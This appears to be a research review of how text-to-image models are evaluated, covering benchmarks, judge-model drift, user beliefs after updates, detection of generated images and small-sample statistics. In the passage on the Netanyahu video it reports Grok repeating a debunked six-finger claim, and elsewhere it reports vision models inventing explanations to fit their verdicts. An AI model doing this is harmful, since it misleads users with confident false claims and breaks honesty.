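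Comparing two images is also easier for judge models than scoring each one separately. In one test by Li and colleagues, a small judge model picked the same image as people 49% of the time when it scored the images separately and 60.5% of the time when it saw them together.

### Complaints that rarely become tests

Hayes and colleagues sorted users' complaints into 27 types of failure. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each type, ran them on five downloadable models, and had people judge the images. The table shows some of the results for Flux, the best of the five.

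| Type of failure | Example of a request | Images right |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of different objects | A red sheep driving a white car | 93% |
| Position | A puppy balancing on a dog's head | 50% |
| Cause and effect | A scientist recoiling as chemicals spill and mix | 45% |
| Physics | A very soft ball hitting a brick wall at 1,000 miles per hour | 43% |
| Texture | A marble boat on a sea of sandpaper | 43% |
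| Negation | A park without trees, grass, children or animals | 25% |
| Number of objects | Exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas | 0% |

Popular tests cover counting and negation but mostly leave out physics, cause and effect, and texture. They also leave out perspective (33% right) and the blending of two artistic styles (5%). One likely reason is that people can disagree about the right answer. Anyone can count bananas, but it is harder to say how flat a soft ball should be when it hits a wall. Researchers have trouble with such questions too. On the "surreal" prompts, the scorer disagreed with people about more than half of the images.

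The high score for colours is encouraging, because assigning traits to the wrong character was one of the main faults that Dixon-Luinenburg found in DALL-E 2. The best current products would probably do better on the other scores, since the study covered only older downloadable models. With so few prompts per type, small differences between the rows don't mean much.

### Rules that apply to every object

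*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) uses very plain scenes to avoid arguments about the right answer. Its prompts, published in October 2026, describe coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each prompt gives the total number of objects and at least one rule, which the researchers also wrote in formal logic. A program can then check whether an image satisfies the rule, given a list of the objects in it. For the results below, two of the researchers made these lists by hand.

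| Kind of rule | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | No object is a sphere | 91–98% | 72–75% |
| A number | There are at least three red objects | 87% | 58% |
| Two numbers compared | There are as many spheres as red objects | 100% | 40% |
| A partner for every object | Every cube has a sphere behind it | 67% | 20% |
| A condition on a relation | Only red objects can be to the right of another object | 53% | 30% |

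The last two kinds are difficult because one exception breaks the rule. A picture with three cubes in front of three spheres looks right until someone notices a fourth cube in the corner with nothing behind it.

Counting explains many of GPT-Image-2's failures. When the researchers ignored the total number of objects, its success rate across all single-rule prompts rose from 58% to 83%, while Nano Banana Pro's rose only from 85% to 89%. The researchers ran GPT-Image-2 on a low-quality setting to save money, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.

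Success rates fell sharply as prompts included more rules. Nano Banana Pro succeeded with 85% of prompts that had one rule, 48% of those with three and 20% of those with six. GPT-Image-2 fell from 58% to 20% to zero. If Nano Banana Pro had an independent 85% chance of following each rule, it would have succeeded with about 61% of the three-rule prompts and 38% of the six-rule prompts, so combining rules seems to add some difficulty. There were only 25 combinations of each size, so part of the gap could be chance. Most popular tests have a single condition, and a model that passes several of them separately may still fail a prompt that combines their conditions.

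Some prompts contained contradictory rules, and the instructions told the models to return an empty scene in such cases. Nano Banana Pro did so for 23% of these prompts. GPT-Image-2 almost never did, and instead drew scenes that broke at least one rule.

Abraham and colleagues also tested how well automatic scorers could replace people. They measured how often a scorer rates a correct image above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two methods that rely on a judge model reached 0.80 to 0.92 on images from two downloadable models, whose mistakes were often blatant. On images from the strongest models, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2, they reached only 0.54 to 0.68, because those models' mistakes were typically subtle, such as two objects in the wrong order.

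### Twenty-three dice

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, try to make the judge more reliable by having it mark up the image first. Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 801 hard prompts that test nine abilities:

- exact quantities and measurements
- calculations whose answer isn't in the prompt
- physical consistency
- space and perspective
- text
- symbols, such as circuit diagrams and sheet music
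- consistency between distant parts of an image
- scenes that go against common sense
- knowledge of the world

One prompt calls for 23 dice that add up to 131. If every die showed a six, the total would be 138, so the faces must total exactly seven less, as with sixteen sixes and seven fives. Rolling 23 real dice gives a total of about 80 on average, and 131 only about once in 500 billion attempts. A model that draws a natural-looking scatter of dice therefore has practically no chance of reaching 131, and some part of the system has to work out the faces first.

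The scoring has four steps:

1. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers easy questions, such as whether the top faces are clearly visible. If any answer is no, the image scores zero.
2. The system draws a box around each die, and the judge checks that each box really contains one. If a box is wrong, the system tries again.
3. The judge reads the number on each die.
4. An ordinary program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

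The strict score gives credit only if there are 23 dice and they add up to 131. Under the relaxed score, 23 dice that add up to 120 would get partial credit.

Marking up the image with boxes and lines raised the judge's agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5% on 117 hard questions. When the system couldn't place the marks properly, the researchers left the image out of the average. This happened more often with weaker models, so their scores may be too high.

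The table shows the overall scores out of 100, followed by the strict scores for two of the nine abilities.

| System | Strict | Relaxed | Hidden calculation | Space and perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 37.5 | 52.4 | 53.3 | 28.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 12.5 |
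| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 38.1 | 11.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 | 20.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 | 1.1 | 5.6 |

Nano Banana Pro was the best image model, with a strict score of only 23.9. The top two systems are language models that wrote web page code to draw the picture. For the dice, such a model can write 23 numbers, check that they add up to 131 and have the code draw one die for each. The count is then exact, whereas an image model has to get it right while producing the whole picture.

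Hu and colleagues credit the language models' skill at reasoning. The models could also search the web, which presumably helped with factual prompts. But an AI judge rated their pictures lower for appearance, giving both models 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

A language model can also do the reasoning and leave the drawing to an image model. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. A rewritten prompt might specify 16 dice showing six and 7 dice showing five, so the image model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

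Rewriting helped most with hidden calculations, raising the score from 6.5 to 55.8. That is about as high as GPT-5.6 Sol scored by writing code itself, which suggests that working out the answer had been the main obstacle. Rewriting didn't help with space and perspective, perhaps because the image model still has to work out the geometry from a description in words.

Rewriting does not always help, as a second rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, left GPT-Image-2.5's strict score almost unchanged at 15.1. Rewriting seems most useful when the prompt contains a puzzle that a language model can solve in advance. Users can try this by asking a chat assistant to work out exactly what a picture should contain before they give the prompt to an image generator.

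Small differences between scores for a single ability can be due to chance. When the researchers ran GPT-Image-2.5 on the whole benchmark twice, its overall strict score hardly changed (14.9 and 14.2), but its score for symbols fell from 20.5 to 13.5.

Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 on prompts that the researchers chose to be hard, so the score doesn't measure how often it fails ordinary requests. The researchers began with about 1,600 ideas, most of them from a language model, and tried candidate tasks on five image models. They generally kept a task only if the models' average score was below 35, or below 60 with at least one model scoring zero. They also discarded any task on which three or more models got full marks.

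This selection may also distort comparisons between models. GPT-Image-2 was one of the five models and GPT-Image-2.5 wasn't, so the newer model's lead (14.9 to 10.2) could come partly from removing tasks the older one did well on. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and used models from several companies to reduce it.

Models that do well on GenOlympiad also tend to do well in human votes. But Nano Banana Pro, the best image model on the benchmark, ranked only in the middle on three voting sites. People who vote for the better picture evidently consider more than whether it follows the prompt.

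### When the scorer falls behind

The best model in the original GenEval study scored 0.61 in 2023, and recent models score about 0.90. The benchmark still marks about one basic request in ten as failed, but many of those failures are scoring errors.

The system in *EPIC* (2026) scored 90.0% on GenEval. In an audit, GPT-5.5 judged 227 of its images that the scorer had failed and accepted 190 of them, or 84%. For example, the scorer had found no carrot in a picture of a blue carrot and no backpack in a picture of a backpack. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, and the images the scorer had passed were all correct, the system's true score would be about 98%. But the audit didn't include the passed images, and GPT-5.5 could be too lenient.

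Human judgements give stronger evidence. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 on images from eight models, and three people checked each image. The table compares six models' scores on the original prompts.

| Model | GenEval's scorer | People | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | +3.1 |
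| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | +10.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% | +8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | +17.7 |

When the images change but the scorer stays the same, the scorer gradually agrees less with people, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one drawn by BAGEL a bench.

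Drift can also put models in the wrong order. GenEval's scorer ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, below BAGEL and Qwen-Image, while people ranked it above both. People passed 96.7% of the Gemini images when a language model had expanded the prompts, so the benchmark has become too easy to reveal differences between the best models. Researchers still use GenEval, though. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) reported GenEval scores from the original detector.

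Kamath and colleagues wrote a harder replacement, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts that each combine three to ten parts. One of the longest describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. In their human study, the best result was 85.3% for individual parts but only 35.8% for whole prompts. That is close to the roughly 38% expected if a model had an independent 85.3% chance of getting each part right. A user who sees a model fail the flamingo prompt may conclude that it can't handle complicated scenes, when it usually gets most of the parts right.

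A model that scores low on GenEval 2 may still be able to produce the picture after several tries. The *EPIC* system checks each image against the prompt, then edits it or starts again, up to 32 images. It used an average of about 14 images per prompt and raised one FLUX.2 model's score from 34% to 71%, as measured by GenEval 2's automatic scorer.

That scorer has a judge model answer one question about each part of the prompt, then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the judge gives to the right answers. If those probabilities are 95%, 95% and 10% for three parts, the geometric mean is 45%, while an ordinary average would be 67%, so a single failure lowers the score more. When Kamath and colleagues tested this method, it rated a correct image above an incorrect one about 94.5% of the time.

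When Abraham and colleagues tested the same method, it did little better than guessing on images from the strongest models. Their judge, GPT-4o, is older than the one Kamath and colleagues used, and their prompts contained trickier rules. They also scored each model's images separately, whereas the 94.5% comes from a mixture of strong and weak models, whose correct and incorrect images are probably easier to tell apart.

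Using a judge model instead of a detector doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues tried three judges released between August 2024 and September 2025. With the single-question method, each judge agreed well with people about images from models older than itself, but less well about images from newer ones. Asking about each part separately reduced the problem, though they warn that this method may also drift as image models change.

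## Do users revise their beliefs when models change?

Users' beliefs can go out of date, as GenEval's scorer did. Someone who learned from DALL-E 2 that image generators can't spell was right in 2022 but would be wrong about GPT Image 2.

### How a correct belief becomes wrong

The most obvious cause is a new version, and similar names make new versions easy to miss. Google has used the name Nano Banana for at least five image models: the original, Pro, 2, 2 Lite and 2.1. Nano Banana 2.1 did far better than Nano Banana Pro in Cazzaniga's clock test, so what a user has learned about one may be wrong for the other. Users also mix up the names. One thread on Google's developer forum is titled *Low image quality in Nano Banana Pro 2 on Vertex AI Studio*, which combines two of them.

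Some variants exist mainly to save time. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite reworks AI image-making in just 4 seconds* that Nano Banana 2 Lite makes an image in about four seconds. The name suggests a faster version of the same model, so users may assume that what they know about Nano Banana 2 still holds. Companies can also change the assistant or filter around an image model without telling anyone.

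A newer model can be worse at a particular job even if it is better overall. In the forum thread *Nano banana 2 performance*, one user said that the original Nano Banana was good at editing faces from a reference photo, while its successors sometimes invented details. The user created characters with the original and added lettering with Nano Banana Pro. This is one person's impression, but it shows a user keeping a separate mental model for each version.

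### When an improvement makes results worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when an update invalidates what people have learned about an AI's errors. In their example, a doctor uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make worse decisions about them.

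The researchers call an update compatible if the new system still gets right everything that the old one did. They measure this with a score:

compatibility = cases that both systems get right / cases that the old system gets right

Suppose the old system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the new one in 85. The new one makes 15 errors, and in the worst case the old one got all 15 right. Both systems are then right in only 65 cases, so the score is 65/80, or about 81%, even though accuracy went up.

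Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people by hiring online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not. A player could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would average 3.2 cents per object.

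Marvin's errors followed a simple rule that players could discover, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, Marvin now failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and these players did better after the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These players did worse than those whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn the new rule from their losses.

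Image generators differ from Marvin in ways that probably affect how users revise their beliefs. Their failures vary with the seed, so users have no simple rule to learn. Users also usually see the result at once, so someone who believes a model can draw something will soon find out if it no longer can. But someone who believes a model can't write text may stop asking for it and never see the improvement. Outdated beliefs about what models can't do therefore probably last longer than those about what they can.

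Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with image generators. The nearest evidence is from Jahani and colleagues. Their participants adapted their prompts to the model they had, but each participant used only one model.

### Has Nano Banana 2 got worse?

Users also believe the opposite, that a model has lost abilities it once had. TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* (August 2026) describes a Reddit thread in which people compared Nano Banana 2 with ChatGPT. One user said Nano Banana 2 had undergone "a serious downgrade". Another, a paying subscriber, complained of flat or cartoonish images no matter how detailed the prompt, and suspected that Google had deliberately lowered the model's performance.

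The journalist, Graham Barlow, found no announcement of any change to Nano Banana 2 since February. But in July Google had released a new text model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and changed how the Gemini app selects and coordinates its models. Barlow suggested that a different text model might interpret prompts differently and so change the pictures. That could explain some of the complaints, but similar ones dated back to May, before these changes.

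Barlow then gave both products the same three prompts, for a dragon flying overhead, a couple in their fifties in a café, and a full English breakfast. Barlow preferred ChatGPT's dragon and couple, partly because two buses outside Gemini's café seemed to face each other in traffic. The breakfasts were closer, though some of the text on Gemini's menu wasn't real words. Barlow concluded that Nano Banana 2 had probably stayed the same while ChatGPT had improved, which made Nano Banana 2 look worse by comparison.

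That is a plausible explanation, but the test can't confirm it. Barlow compared two products in August, while the complaint was about a change in one product between spring and summer. The article shows one image per product for each prompt, and Barlow knew which product had made each image. Someone who had kept Nano Banana 2 images and their prompts from March could have rerun the prompts and asked another person to compare the old and new images without knowing their dates.

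The ranking may not have lasted long. Google later released Nano Banana 2.1, and the full headline of TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* expresses surprise at "how close they are".

### A fault that users tracked down

Images can get worse even when the company hasn't released a new model. In July 2026, users of Google's developer forum reported that Nano Banana was returning blurred patches of colour with hardly recognisable subjects. The first poster in *Intermittent Blurry Image Generations with Nano Banana Using Identical Prompts* used the same prompt and settings each time and got both sharp and blurred images.

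Other users narrowed down the cause. One opened the panel that shows the model's intermediate work and found an intact, lower-resolution picture. Others found that the same requests worked at 1K, the smallest size, but failed at 2K and 4K. They concluded that Google's system was making the pictures correctly and then damaging them while enlarging them.

This was well investigated, though the explanation may be incomplete. Other posts in the same thread describe distorted 1K images and invented details that hadn't appeared the day before. One user got clean images from the same model through an outside provider, but people on other outside services still had the problem. Users also complained that Google's status page showed nothing wrong. In a second thread, *Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 Broken Output*, someone replied with an apology for the disruption and wrote, "We're looking into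 it".

A user who said that week that Nano Banana had got worse was right about the product. But the fault doesn't explain the Reddit complaints, which were about a cartoonish style rather than fog, and some of which were made two months earlier.

Complaints that OpenAI's image generators have got worse vary in how much evidence the user has. In *Sudden severe drop in ChatGPT image quality and reference adherence*, a user reports a change after an outage and has thousands of earlier images in the same style to compare with, which is a much better basis for the claim than memory. In *Drastically worse GPT Image 2 quality over the last 24 hours*, a reply sensibly suggests running the same prompt with the same settings, and checking whether other people get the same result, before assuming that the model has permanently got worse. In TechRadar's *‘The noise patterns are awful’*, a tester agrees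 with the complaint about the new ChatGPT Images 2.5.

### Changes to what nobody specified

Users can also notice a change in a model that keeps every ability they would test for. In August, *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes by comparing 14 accelerated image models with the slower models they are meant to replace. A typical slow model in the study removes noise in 30 steps, while its replacement takes four or even one.

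The researchers used prompts like "a photo of a car", which leave the colour open. They covered 48 everyday objects with four wordings each, and made 64 images per prompt with each model. An AI model then labelled the object's colour, choosing from 11 names or "unclear". For each prompt, they compared how often each colour appeared:

difference = ½ × (the gaps between the two models' shares, added up over all colours)

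If the slow model's cars are 40% grey, 30% red and 30% blue, and the fast model's are 20% grey, 50% red and 30% blue, the gaps are 20, 20 and 0 percentage points. The difference is therefore 0.20, which means one in five of one model's cars would have to change colour for the two models to match.

Chance alone makes two sets of images differ. In a simulation with no real difference between the models, this formula still gave about 0.20 on average, even with 64 images from each. The researchers therefore estimated how much two sets from the same slow model would differ and subtracted that amount. (A user comparing three old cars with three new ones has no such correction.)

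After the correction, the colour differences ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Backgrounds changed less, by 0.028 to 0.115 in the six pairs with published figures, and viewpoints changed very little. The direction of the colour shift depended on the method of acceleration. Two fast versions of SDXL, Turbo and DMD2, made fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while a fast version of FLUX did the opposite. People's labels for 1,000 of the images largely confirmed which models had changed most.

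Standard scores for image quality, variety and match to the prompt would not have revealed these colour shifts. Changes in any one of the five scores tested explained at most 5% of the variation in colour shifts between objects. Each picture of a red car matches the prompt "a photo of a car", so the shift appears only across many pictures.

When the prompt named a colour, the difference between the fast and slow models shrank by 74% to 90% in the five pairs tested. So most of the change was in the learned default, the colour a model uses when the prompt doesn't name one. A user who always typed "a car" and liked the grey ones would be right that the model had changed, but could probably still get a grey car by asking for one.

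Much of Turbo's shift came from making less varied images. When the researchers selected Turbo images to match the slow model's variety, the average difference over colour, background, lighting and viewpoint fell from 0.093 to 0.026. Less variety is a loss for someone who wants ten different ideas from one prompt, even if the model can still draw any of the ten on request.

The study used models that anyone can download, and it gives no reason to think that Google had secretly replaced Nano Banana 2 with a faster version. But it suggests asking whether the Reddit complaints describe a changed default or a lost ability. If "a dragon" used to give a photographic dragon and now gives a cartoon, while "a photograph of a dragon" still works, the default has changed. If the explicit request now fails too, the product has lost an ability. The subscriber's remark about detailed prompts suggests a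 lost ability, but nobody published the old and new images needed to check.

### The sixth finger

Outdated beliefs about image generators also affect people who have never used one. Many people believe that AI can't draw hands, so they treat an extra finger as proof that a picture is fake.

On 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a press briefing by video. A screenshot in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers circulated on X with the caption "humans usually dont have 6 fingers.... AI does." In *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, Thompson (2026) checked the full video for the fact-checking site Lead Stories and found that each hand had five fingers and that the apparent sixth was a shadow on the side of the palm.

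The screenshot fed a rumour that Netanyahu was dead and that the Israeli government was using AI to hide his death. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six social networks between 9 and 17 March, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026). The rumour had other sources, including a cancelled visit by American envoys, so we can't tell how much the finger contributed.

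X's own chatbot, Grok, made things worse by repeating the same folk theory to users who asked it for a second opinion. According to Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, Grok told users that the hand clearly showed six fingers, "a classic AI artifact", after fact-checkers had debunked the claim.

Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands to show five fingers on each. Some people still didn't believe it, arguing that the coffee should have spilled or that a screen on the counter showed the wrong year. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says the episode shows that the risk of AI-made disinformation "cuts both ways", since people may also reject real footage.

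An extra finger becomes weaker evidence that a picture is fake as models improve. Suppose 20% of generated hands have an extra finger, while 0.2% of real photographs seem to show one because of a shadow or blur. An extra finger then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 100. If better models cut the 20% to 2%, it multiplies the odds by only 10. The evidence is weaker still in a video, because someone who searches thousands of frames for an odd hand will probably find one even in genuine footage.

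A hand with five fingers was never good evidence that a picture is real, because even the older model, with the same figures, draws 80% of hands without an extra finger. Netanyahu answered the accusation by raising his hands, but a current generator could probably have drawn them. The coffee shop's own pictures of the visit were better evidence because they came from another source.

### Can people still spot generated images?

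The advice to look at hands comes from a time when it worked better. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) collects such advice from news guides, research papers and Reddit, and sorts the visible flaws into five kinds: impossible anatomy, a glossy or plastic style, objects that couldn't work, broken physics and unlikely social scenes. The researchers tested 50,444 people on 450 generated images and 149 real ones. Accuracy depended on the kind of flaw, the complexity of the scene, how long people could look, and whether someone had selected the more convincing images beforehand. The generators, however, dated from 2024 or earlier.

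More recent experiments give very different accuracy figures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell difficult Midjourney examples from real pictures. They were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 1,664 participants each judge ten real portraits and ten made in July 2025 by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. These participants were right 85.2% of the time.

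These figures don't show that people improved, because Pavão chose difficult images on purpose and the two studies used different generators. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) found that the choice of generator alone can greatly change how often people recognise fakes. In that study, 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated photographs of the kind that people submit in disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Their overall accuracy was 64.8%. The table shows how often they recognised the images from each generator as fake.

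| Generator | Fakes recognised |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Nano Banana) | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 48.5% |

Someone who had practised on Qwen's images could reasonably believe that fakes are easy to spot, and would then do no better than chance on Nano Banana Pro's. People also called 35.8% of the real photographs fake. They did worst on real receipts, calling 51.3% of them fake. This may be because people expect AI to garble text and so suspect any crumpled or badly printed receipt, but the error rates alone can't confirm this.

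Kim and Kim asked participants which signs they had used. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later compared these answers with accuracy for nearly the same people, adjusting for age, sex and device, in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. Of the nine visual signs listed, only texture was associated with higher accuracy, by just 3.8 percentage points. Participants who said they had looked at the eyes or for abnormal text were less accurate than others. The most commonly used sign, a painting-like appearance (68.6% of participants), had no clear association with accuracy.

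The study suggests that naming a sign of a fake is a poor guide to whether someone can spot one. It doesn't prove that looking at eyes misleads people, because those who find the task hard may check more things. It also provides little evidence about hands, which close-ups of faces rarely show.

Asking a chatbot is not yet a safe alternative. Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 AI models. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as generated. The models' explanations depended mostly on their verdicts. They described a face as too smooth when they had classified it as generated, whether or not it was, much as Grok cited a finger that wasn't there.

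### Who revises and who doesn't

Some people revise their beliefs quickly. A poster on OpenAI's forum proposed closing the wine glass thread once the problem seemed to be gone. In July 2026, the journalist Paulo Vargas tried image generators from Meta, Google and OpenAI and reported that the obvious failures were fading, while newer flaws were "harder to laugh off" (Vargas 2026, *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*). Both had a reason to look at recent images. People who write about their discoveries are also easier to find than those who gave up in 2022 and never tried again.

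Age and experience may matter, but the evidence is indirect. In the portrait study, accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for those in their sixties. Among participants using phones, those who encountered AI images more often did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.25). Older people may rely on outdated signs, but eyesight and small screens could also explain the gap, as the decline with age was much steeper on phones than on computers. Kim and Kim say they can't show adaptation without data from more than one point in time.

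Seeing more images doesn't seem to be enough to improve people's judgement, at least in the short term. Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues were right about 63.2% of their first five images and 64.2% of their last five. Pavão also found only limited improvement when people repeated the test. People may learn even less in everyday life, because they notice clumsy fakes with six-fingered hands but rarely find out that a convincing picture was generated. As a result, counting fingers can seem to work every time they try it.

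There is also little research on the signs people use to identify generated images. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes human perception of these flaws as under-explored, and reports a survey in which people marked the suspicious parts of 52 generated images. The survey included no real photographs, so it can show which signs people associate with AI but not how often those signs lead them to mistake a real photograph for a generated one.

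To find out who revises their beliefs, researchers would have to test the same people's predictions before and after a major release. They would need to include people who had stopped using image generators, since their beliefs may be the most out of date. Companies could study part of the question from their own records by checking whether users who gave up on a request after it failed ever tried it again with a newer model.

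## Why do small tests mislead, and how can they be made sound?

A user who gives up on a picture after four bad images may be stopping too soon. If a model gets the picture right 40% of the time, about 13% of people who make four images will see only failures (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), and they could honestly report that the model can't do it.

### How much can a few images show?

Suppose all n images fail. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out only the rates that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

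highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The same reasoning gives the lowest plausible rate after n successes, which is 0.05^(1/n).

| Images | If all fail, the success rate could be as high as | If all succeed, it could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

After four failures, the model could still be right about half the time. Even after 20, it could be right one time in seven.

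The usual 95% margin of error for the share of successes is 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n), where n is the number of images tested. This formula is unreliable for small tests. If every image fails, the share and the margin are both 0, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this method on simulated test results for language models. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

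They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for pass/fail tests. The Wilson interval runs the following distance either side of its midpoint:

midpoint = (successes + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

distance = 1.96 × √(successes × failures / n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

The interval's midpoint is roughly the success rate a user would get after adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the count. This keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when every image fails.

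These formulas assume that each image is a fresh draw, which requires a new seed each time. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for two objects of various kinds against various backgrounds. One seed gave 14 correct images out of 16, and another gave three. The researchers picked out these two seeds as examples, but success rates also varied in a larger test, from 28.3% to 41.0% across five seeds that each produced 480 images of four objects. The seed tends to determine where the objects go, and some layouts have more room for four objects than others.

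Someone who uses a single seed to measure a success rate is therefore partly measuring the seed.

Chance affects scores much less when a test uses many prompts. When Lei and colleagues repeated their benchmark of altered natural laws with five seeds, the ten downloadable models' scores on the hardest prompts had standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1. Results for a single prompt can vary far more. *TIQA* (2026), a study of lettering in generated images, found that Seedream 4.5 often scored high on average but varied widely between seeds, while the older SDXL was more consistently poor.

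### Is the new version better?

Suppose the old version of a model gets 6 of 10 images right and the new version gets 8. The Wilson intervals are 31% to 83% for the old version and 49% to 94% for the new one, so they overlap heavily.

Another check is to imagine writing the 14 successes and 6 failures on cards, shuffling them and dealing two piles of ten. The piles would differ by at least two successes 63% of the time by chance alone. A difference this large would be common even if nothing had changed, but the test doesn't show that the versions are equally good. If the true rates were 60% and 80%, a tester would need about 80 images from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

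The same problem affects rankings of models. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) argues that a trustworthy comparison should put the models in the same order when the seeds change.

### Which images get posted?

If 10,000 people each try a prompt once and it fails 1% of the time, about 100 of them will get a failure they can post. Someone who scrolls past a dozen of these will naturally think the failure is common. If the prompt failed half the time, there would be about 5,000 failures to post, but a person who sees only a dozen can't tell whether the failure rate is 1% or 50%. Successes can mislead in the same way, since a prompt that works 1% of the time will give about 100 people a good picture to post.

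Collecting more posts doesn't help if people still choose what to post after seeing the result. A forum could get a much better estimate if 20 members agreed in advance to run the prompt once each and post whatever they got.

A single user can make the same mistake. Someone who tries 50 different prompts, each with a 5% chance of failing, has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the failed prompt happens to mention glass, the user may decide that the model has trouble with glass. That idea is reasonable to test, but the test needs new images because the user got the idea from the old one.

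### Why a failed prompt doesn't prove inability

Even if one prompt fails a thousand times, another way of asking might still work. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained small diffusion models on tiny pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. They made these requests using numbers for size and colour rather than sentences.

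At intervals during training, the researchers tried three ways of getting the picture:

- They made the plain request.
- They exaggerated the request by specifying a stronger blue than they wanted.
- They changed the numbers inside the network that represented colour.

None of the methods worked before about 6,000 training steps. From then on, both alternatives to the plain request consistently produced small blue circles. The plain request reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some of the five training runs and failed in the others. So the models gained the ability before a plain request could bring it out, and in some runs the plain request never did.

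Park and colleagues found something similar with photographs of celebrities. One model trained without any pictures of women in hats still didn't draw them on request after 2 million training steps, but it did when the researchers adjusted its internal numbers.

Missing words in captions made the problem worse. The researchers removed the word "red" from half the descriptions of red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the models hadn't seen. The models succeeded with the exaggerated request after about 1,000 steps, but three of five runs were still failing with the plain one after 2,000. Park and colleagues compare this with a generator that draws a red strawberry when the prompt asks for a yellow one. The half-full wine glass could be a similar case, since people seldom write "half full" in a caption.

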